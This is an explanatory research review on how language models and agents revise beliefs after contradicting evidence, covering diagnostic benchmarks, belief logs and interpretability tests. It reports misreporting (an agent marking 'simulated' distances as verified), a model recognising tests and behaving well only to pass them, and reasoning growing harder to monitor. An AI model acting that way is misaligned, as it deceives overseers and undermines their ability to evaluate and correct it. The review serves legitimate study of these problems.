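To find out why the evidence did not lead to better diagnoses, Gogleva and colleagues presented it to the models directly, with varying amounts of help. In the easiest test, a model saw two possible faults, the reading each predicted for an experiment, and the actual reading. For example, fault A might predict 0.80, fault B might predict 0.55, and the actual reading might be 0.57. The model had to say whether the result supported A, B or neither. In a second test, the researchers also told the model that it believed one of the two, and asked whether it should keep or revise that belief.

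When the result clearly favored one fault, the models revised a contradicted belief 94% to 100% of the time. Six of the seven also kept a supported belief almost every time, while DeepSeek V3 kept it 74% of the time. They did worse when both faults would produce nearly the same reading, so the result favored neither. In the first test, they recognized this only 30% to 53% of the time, and in the second, each model abandoned its belief for no good reason in 5 to 13 of 43 cases. Gemma made a similar mistake when it changed its answers to follow an adviser who was only guessing.

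In a third test, the models read the complete log of a real investigation, typically about 22 experiments long and almost always run by Opus 4.6. In the first of three versions, the researchers gave the models two candidate faults and the readings each would produce in every experiment. In the second, they gave only the two candidates, and in the third, they asked for the fault without suggesting any. The last column shows how often each model had found the fault in its own investigations of the same 43 organisms.

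| Model | Candidates and predictions | Candidates only | No candidates | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

The high scores in the first column show that the models could find the decisive result in a long log. Every model did much worse when it had to work out itself what results each fault would produce. Some were barely better than the 50% expected from choosing between the two candidates at random. Better experiments also helped the weaker models. GPT-4o found 9% of the faults in its own investigations but 37% from the logs.

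Qwen named the right fault 77% of the time without any candidates, but picked it from a pair only 53% of the time, even though picking from a pair should be easier. The versions of the test therefore don't simply get harder as the researchers remove help.

Gogleva and colleagues suggest that to predict the effects of a fault, a language model needs a causal model of the organism, which it would have to build from the log. The lamp learners had an easier task because the fan rule and the load rule each came with predictions, which they only had to compare with what happened. The language models could also make this kind of comparison, but they struggled to build the causal model that produces the predictions. However, the researchers calculated the predictions from the true network, so it is unclear how well even a perfect reasoner could derive them from 22 experiments.

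### Newer models and a failing greenhouse

The strongest model in that study, Claude Opus 4.6, is now several generations old. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a similar problem. In one part of the benchmark, ACED-REPAIR, the output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data center, has dropped. The agent has about 25 controls and can run 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix.

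In one greenhouse scenario from the benchmark, the irrigation system runs about 12 times a day, but the best setting is about 26. This causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves. Some treatments reduce the damage without removing the cause. Soil moisture correlates with yield only because both depend on which batch of plants is growing. The variables have realistic names, but the benchmark assigns their causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help much.

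A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known fix. The agent must also identify the misleading correlations, state whether each important control helps or harms, and name a measurement that tracks the hidden cause. ACED accepts an answer only if both the fix and this explanation pass. GPT-6 Astra's answers passed for 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol's for 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's for 17%.

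The gap between fixing and explaining therefore persists in newer models. Across all 12 models, only 55% of working fixes came with an explanation that passed. Each explanation had several parts, so some that failed were probably partly right.

Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each investigation got. These figures come from each model's first run. Sol's answers passed for 43% of the systems in its first run, compared with an average of 32% across its three runs.

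| Milestone | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that affects the cause, by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% |
| Also tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% |
| Tried a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| Recommended a working fix and explained it | 41% | 43% | 17% |

The two GPT-6 models usually found the right control but often missed the right dose or a second control that was needed. Opus more often failed to test a relevant control in the helpful direction. In some systems, the ordinary records suggest changing a control in the wrong direction, so an agent has to test the opposite change. Agents that had tried a working fix recommended one 95% of the time.

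No model fixed more than 6% of either the systems with two independent causes or those in which a treatment helps one group and harms another. In both types, an agent that stops after finding one cause has an incomplete model of the system. Fixing a simpler system may require almost no causal understanding. A program that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and tested the top few fixed about 51% of all the systems, nearly as many as Astra, which fixed 53%.

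Some agents also lost track of evidence. At each turn, an agent normally saw only its latest result and its own notes, although it could run code on the earlier data. When Chen and colleagues showed Astra the full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Sol did not improve, but its results are hard to interpret because its acceptance rate ranged from 22% to 43% across three identical runs.

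### When the data contradict what a model knows

Those benchmarks make prior knowledge useless or unreliable, but in real science an agent can rely on it instead of the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked agents 18 questions about real single-cell biology and edited the underlying data files. They removed the evidence for the correct answer in some versions and reversed it in others so that the data supported a different option.

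In one run, researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data and asked the agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway because it was "the only option left".

Agents based on three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they answered 83% correctly without any data. When the data pointed to a different answer, only 61% of runs followed the data. Only 41% of runs answered the original question correctly, reacted when the evidence disappeared, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

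An agent may be right to keep a well-established answer, because one unusual dataset is more likely to contain a mistake than to overturn known biology. But it should then report that the data conflict with its answer, and most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could therefore interpret the evidence, but often relied on prior knowledge when they recognized the genes.

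### Contrary evidence in long runs

A mistaken belief can also affect many later steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. For each run, Claude identified where the error began and whether anything in the trace contradicted it before the run failed.

Such evidence appeared in 68 runs. The agents acted on it in 7, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. For example, one agent responsible for checking an answer noted that some distances were "simulated", then reported the corresponding gyms as verified.

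In 34 runs, the system did respond to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Only four of these responses removed part of the faulty state, such as a wrong belief or plan, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind the failure, so the same loop came back in another form. The grid agent similarly changed its moves while its reports stayed the same. Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 it would have brought back the faulty plan, instructions or stopping rule.

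The sample leaves out every run in which acting on contrary evidence led to success, so the share of such evidence that agents act on may be higher than the tenth found here. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the error began, so the agent had overlooked it rather than refused to revise an established belief. Wang and colleagues also had no independent human check of Claude's labels. A content filter cut short more than half of one system's runs, so some agents may have lost the chance to correct their errors.

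### What a log of beliefs shows

If agents keep beliefs that the evidence contradicts, one possible remedy is to make them write the beliefs down and update them explicitly. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes a way to do this, called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. It can also refine a hypothesis or merge several into a new one. The software records every step in a log that the agent can add to but not rewrite.

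Takahara and Mizoguchi asked agents which crystal structures a particular simulator favors for a family of compounds, and why. In one run, the agent assigned a probability of 0.50 to an explanation based on the compounds' electronic structure, then lowered the probability to 0.14 after testing the explanation. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. Another hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 and became part of the final rule. Confidence revisions are easy to distinguish from proposed structural revisions in the log, because each proposed structural revision appears as a new hypothesis linked to the old one.

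An agent that only made and revised plans recorded no belief updates in three runs. This is partly because it had no tool for recording beliefs, and it may have updated its beliefs without writing them down.

It is hard to tell from the log whether the agent's reasoning changed or only its recorded probabilities did. The language model chooses each probability itself instead of calculating it from the evidence with a formula, and the agent also decides whether its own evidence is trustworthy. The probability determines when the agent can declare a verdict, but the language model chooses the experiments and makes the predictions using everything in its context, so it could lower a probability to 0.14 and go on reasoning as before. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 fell below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for good hypotheses, or may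 not have tested its favorites hard enough.

The agent's final rules correctly predicted the structures of compounds it had not examined when it formed the rules. This is good evidence that the rules are general, but not that the logged probabilities guided the agent to them. Researchers could test for this influence by swapping the probabilities of two hypotheses in the log and seeing whether the agent's next experiments and predictions changed. They would need to intervene because, as Zhang and Li prove, two agents can produce identical traces and still respond differently when the evidence changes.

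*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) examines agents playing a game with hidden roles. Agents that kept an explicit record of their suspicions won more often for the "good" side, but their actions often did not match the record. The study does not determine whether the recorded beliefs helped or the agents just benefited from a more structured prompt.

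A recorded hypothesis is more closely linked to an agent's predictions when the hypothesis itself computes them. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps several competing causal models in executable form. After a failed prediction, the agent can change a model's parameters, equations, causal links or hidden variables. It then checks the revised model against all its earlier experiments.

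In one simulated world, the agent had to discover an unfamiliar law of force. It began with a force proportional to 1/r, where r is distance. The predicted force was too strong at intermediate distances, so by round 30 the agent had added a factor that made the force fall off faster. Errors remained at short distances, and by round 59 it had replaced r with √(r² + ε²), where ε is a small constant. The two are almost equal unless r is small, so this fixed the short-range errors while barely changing the predictions elsewhere. Both steps were structural revisions, because they changed the equation that produced the predictions.

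Zhao and colleagues also gave the recorded causal models to a different language model, Qwen3.6. Its explanations of the simulated worlds scored 30.7% when it worked alone, 48.9% with causal models it had developed itself, and 74.0% with ones developed by GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing only the record therefore changed the results substantially. Some of the improvement may have come from Qwen copying a better explanation from the record, but its prediction errors also fell sharply.

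## What the tests can and cannot show

Zhao and colleagues' swap of Qwen's causal models was an intervention, one of seven kinds of test that researchers used in the earlier cases. The table shows the result to expect from each test, depending on how the system responded to a contradiction.

| Test | After a confidence revision | After an exception | After a structural revision | Main way the test misleads |
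|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the failed case | Old answer, less firmly held | New answer, if the exception covers the repeat | New answer | A memorized correction looks like a new rule. |
| Try unseen cases | Old answers, less firmly held | Old answers | The new rule's answers | The rules may agree on the cases chosen. |
| Restore the old conditions | Old answers, still less firmly held | Old answers at full confidence | Old answers wherever the new rule agrees with the old one | The system may have stopped learning or stored a separate model. |
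| Intervene on a suspected new variable | No effect | Effect on the listed cases only | Effect on every case the variable governs | The intervention can create a connection the system doesn't use. |
| Retrain on the old behavior | Fast return | Fast return | Slow return, if the old mechanism is gone | Generally useful features also speed up learning. |
| Compare internals or code | Same procedure with different numbers | Old procedure plus a special case | Different variables, relations or procedure | The difference may not affect behavior. |
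| Ask the system | It reports more doubt | It describes a special case | It states a new rule | The report may not describe the process that produced the answer. |

None of the studies in the earlier sections ran all seven tests. Most experiments on chat models ran only the first, which can't distinguish an exception from a new rule. That test also requires the repeat to count as the same case, which never happens with the oddities learner because each of its exceptions covers a single press.

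Restoring the old conditions distinguishes a different pair of learners. When the fan is off again, only the one-rate learner is less sure than before that the lamp will light. But an agent can do well under old conditions for uninteresting reasons. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can appear stable because it has stopped updating, replays all its past experience, or keeps a separate model for every task. To rule these out, researchers need to know what the agent stores and how much it computes, as well as what it does.

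### What agreement on a test leaves open

If two systems give the same output for every input in a test, nothing calculated from those outputs can tell the systems apart, however many inputs there were. The same is true of systems whose answers vary by chance if both give each answer with the same probability.

A list of exceptions can imitate any rule on a finite test. A system can keep its old rule and store the new rule's answer for each test input on which the two disagree. If the test has m inputs, the system needs at most m stored answers to get a perfect score.

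Many rules can also fit the same test results. A lamp in a room with five appliances, each on or off, can be tested in 2⁵ = 32 settings. If someone tests 20 of them, the lamp could be lit or dark in each of the other 12, so 2¹² = 4,096 different rules fit the results. One of them may be the load rule, and many of the others are the load rule with exceptions.

Researchers have to list the possible cases before they can draw a test from them. If they draw m cases at random after the system has finished learning, a system that departs from the rule in a fraction e of cases will pass all m cases with probability (1 − e)ᵐ. A system that departs from the rule 5% of the time has a 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, chance of passing all 60 cases in a test. Sixty correct answers out of 60 are therefore good evidence that a system follows the rule in at least 95% of cases like those, but little evidence about other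 kinds of case.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to weaken this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The original tests had measured how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

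Researchers can make their tests more informative about what they want to know by choosing cases where the candidate mechanisms lead to different predictions, as with the fan and load learners' predictions about the heater.

Researchers should also write down what each mechanism predicts before they run the test. Otherwise, if a learner gives the lamp a 0.5 chance of lighting with the heater on, the researchers could call this either a loss of confidence or a tentative version of the load rule, whichever they preferred.

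Researchers should run the same tests before and after the contradiction. A learner that had always expected heaters to darken lamps would pass the heater test without revising anything. In the Othello experiments, an untrained network scored about as well as a trained one on half of the inductive bias probe, so the trained network's score alone would have been misleading.

### If no input could tell them apart

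Functionalists hold that something counts as a belief or a rule because of its causes and effects. A functionalist could reply that the limit on behavioral evidence doesn't matter. If two systems would behave identically given any possible input, in any order and after any history, they would make the same mistakes, respond in the same way to the next contradiction, and do the same good and harm. An engineer would have no reason to prefer either. On this view, if one system holds a rule and the other holds a list that covers every possible case, the list is just another way of writing the rule.

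*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary pair of networks that supports this reply, although the paper uses it to make a different point. One is an ordinary language model. The other is an exact copy with one extra neuron, which registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections. Both networks give the same output for every input, so it is hard to see why anyone using them should care about the extra neuron.

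The reply is right about such a pair, but it depends on a condition that no test can establish, because the condition covers every possible input and a test covers only some of them. Deployment brings inputs nobody tested, such as the first heater someone plugs in near the lamp. A language model accepts almost any text, so its untested inputs will always vastly outnumber the tested ones.

A functionalist can accept all of this, because the heater was always a possible input. The remaining problem is how to predict what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, and knowing its mechanism is one of the few ways to do that.

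The condition would also have to cover further training. Dolgova and colleagues' proof about training steps implies that two models no user could tell apart might behave differently once a developer fine-tunes them. The functionalist can count training data as another kind of input, but then no number of questions could show that two systems are equivalent.

### One network with thousands of explanations

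It would be simpler if researchers could look inside a network before and after a contradiction and see what had changed. This works best if each network has a single correct explanation.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is so in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, the logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute this in more than one way. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

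The researchers applied two common standards for a good explanation. Under one, they first looked for circuits, subsets of the neurons and connections that still give all the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85. On average, they could assign logical operations to a circuit's neurons in about 536 ways that fitted its activity, which gave 45,543 explanations in total.

The other standard starts from an algorithm and tests it with *interchange interventions*. The researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its internal activity with the activity from a second input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed every check, and their steps could be matched to the network's neurons in 159 ways.

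The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first standard and from 8 to 3,700 by the second.

XOR may be an unusually bad case. Apart from the noise the researchers added, it has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

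Many of these explanations also disagree only about where a computation happens. Someone who wants to know whether a contradiction changed a network's rule can often ignore that disagreement, but not a case where two different algorithms pass every check in the same network.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict what the network does and help people control it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. This reply is good enough for detecting a revision, as long as researchers keep testing. If two valid explanations predict different results for a new input, researchers can try it. If their predictions always match, including for the effects of interventions and retraining, the choice between them makes no practical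 difference, as the pragmatic reply implies. Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help, because simplicity did not single one out in these experiments.

### Matching a network to an arbitrary algorithm

Networks often spread a variable across many neurons. To find it, researchers use an *alignment map*, a function that converts the network's activity into new coordinates. They then run interchange interventions on one or more of these coordinates. They usually train the map to make the interventions succeed.

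Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this method shows nothing if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under some technical assumptions, such as that no layer loses information about the input, such a map can perfectly match any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task.

Their experiments even matched algorithms to networks that couldn't perform the task. One task was completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With a flexible enough map, language models with random weights passed 100% of the checks for an algorithm that solves this task. Since those models had learned nothing, the success must have come from training the map.

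The paper also gives grounds for a reply. Its proof shows that a perfect map exists, but such a map is an extreme case of overfitting. When the researchers trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed. Linear maps, which are simpler, came close to a perfect match only after the language model was fully trained.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the general approach. They accept that the claim "this network implements that algorithm" makes sense only relative to a set of permitted maps, and argue that researchers should settle such questions by looking at generalization and prediction. In a network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, a rotation of the coordinates was enough to reveal the expected algorithm. They also hold that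 a part of a network represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the network uses the information, and the part can misrepresent it. By this standard, the extra neuron in the copied language model represents nothing.

However, restricting researchers to simple maps doesn't remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues looked for a "carry" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. The ones digits produce a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If the model stores the carry as a variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. The researchers found a pattern of activity that had this effect, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

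They then deleted the two dimensions of activity that contained the pattern, and the model still got 98.8% of sums right, down from 99.1%. The map had apparently combined two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one, and one that changes the tens digit. Researchers could use the combination to control the answer, but the model did not seem to need it to add correctly. This isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

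Researchers should follow a successful intervention with a deletion and with tests on new kinds of input. If they are looking for a revision, they should also run the same search on the network as it was before the contradiction and on one with random weights. A variable that appears in all three networks is not evidence that anything changed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges that one network and one algorithm can have several valid alignments. It compares networks using simplified representations of their activity instead of matching individual circuits.

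### How much of a large model researchers can explain

A full account of a large model's mechanisms would make these comparisons easier, but it remains far off. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work. That has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved toward research that can help with safety now or within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are already useful for monitoring, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move by December 2025 (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

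Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is less cautious, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In a well-known early image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense on inspection. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them did.

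Even a correct account of what each neuron responds to would solve only part of the problem. Méloux and colleagues could record the activity of every neuron in their XOR network for every input, and they still had thousands of explanations to choose from. But such an account would make it much easier to think of candidate mechanisms and decide where to intervene.

### What models report about their own changes

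Asking a model what changed is the easiest test. But a fine-tuned model has no access to its old weights, so it can only describe its present state, not compare it with the earlier one. Researchers have to collect the model's reports before and after training and compare them.

Some evidence suggests models can describe behavior they learned in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and others fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as taking economic risks or writing insecure code. The examples never named the behavior, but the models could describe it afterwards, and one described its own code as insecure. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and others trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. A model predicted its own answers better than a second model trained on those answers did. It still predicted itself accurately after the researchers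 deliberately changed its behavior. These self-prediction results held only for simple tasks.

A model's reports about its own mechanisms look less reliable. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in school of adding the ones digits and carrying the 1. It probably learned the explanation from human writing and the procedure from having to get sums right.

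A model could therefore correctly report that it now predicts the lamp will stay dark with the fan on, but give the wrong explanation. Its account of the rule is a useful hypothesis to test, but weak evidence by itself.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models think. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model revises a belief without writing anything down, a researcher who reads only its written reasoning will miss the change.

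### A before-and-after protocol

One experiment can combine several of these tests. The earlier network learned about the lamp from records of every appliance in the room. The lamp lit in all of the records, and the network gives it about a 0.95 chance of lighting no matter which other appliances are on. Researchers want to know how the network responds to the lamp failing to light ten times with the fan on.

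They begin by writing down what each candidate mechanism predicts after the failures. The figures come from the four lamp learners.

| Question | One-rate | Oddities | Fan | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All appliances off | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Original fan on | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Heater on | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Battery-powered fan on | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

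No two columns are the same, so the four questions can separate all four candidates. The researchers also decide in advance how close an answer has to be to count as a match, for example within 0.1. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. **Test the original network.** The researchers save a copy and ask it the four questions. They never reveal whether the lamp would really light, because that would be new evidence for the network to learn from.
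2. **Contradict one copy only.** They train one copy on the ten failures with the fan on. They train a control copy for just as long on ten presses with the fan on in which the lamp lights.
3. **Repeat the questions.** Suppose the contradicted copy answers 0.93, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.90, in the order of the table, while the control stays above 0.9 throughout. The contradicted copy matches the load rule, and the control shows that neither further training nor the fan alone caused the change.
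4. **Draw new appliances.** The network might instead have picked up separate exceptions for mains-powered fans and for heaters. The researchers therefore choose 20 other appliances at random, ten that draw a lot of current and ten that draw little. A network with only those two exceptions would expect the lamp to light every time, so it would agree with the load rule on ten of the 20. A network that guessed would agree on all 20 about once in a million tries.
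5. **Intervene, then delete.** The researchers look for activity that distinguishes heavy loads from light ones. They copy it from a question about a kettle into a question about a phone charger, which should change the predicted result from lit to dark. Deleting it should make the network expect the lamp to light with the kettle on.
6. **Look for the same variable in the other copies.** They run the same search and the same interventions on the saved copy and the control.
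7. **Try to bring back the old rule.** They retrain the contradicted copy on presses in which the lamp always lights, and count the steps it needs. For comparison, they retrain a network that learned the load rule from the start and never held the old one.

The sixth step may show that the original network already distinguished heavy loads from light ones, perhaps because kettles and heaters appeared in similar records. If copying the activity that represents this difference changes the contradicted copy's predictions about the lamp but not the original network's, only the variable's connection to the lamp is new. This is still a structural revision, because the relations behind the prediction have changed.

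The researchers can also ask a language model for its rule, using a fresh copy so that the question doesn't influence the other tests. If the stated rule differs from all four candidates, they can add a column for it to the table and look for a question where it predicts a different answer from the other four.

The tests may also give conflicting results. Suppose the network's answers match the load rule for all 20 appliances, but deleting the activity from the fifth step doesn't change those answers. The researchers may have found a pattern that the network doesn't use, or the network may have a second way of computing the same answer. Either way, they would know what answers the network gives for appliances like those 20, but not yet how it computes them.
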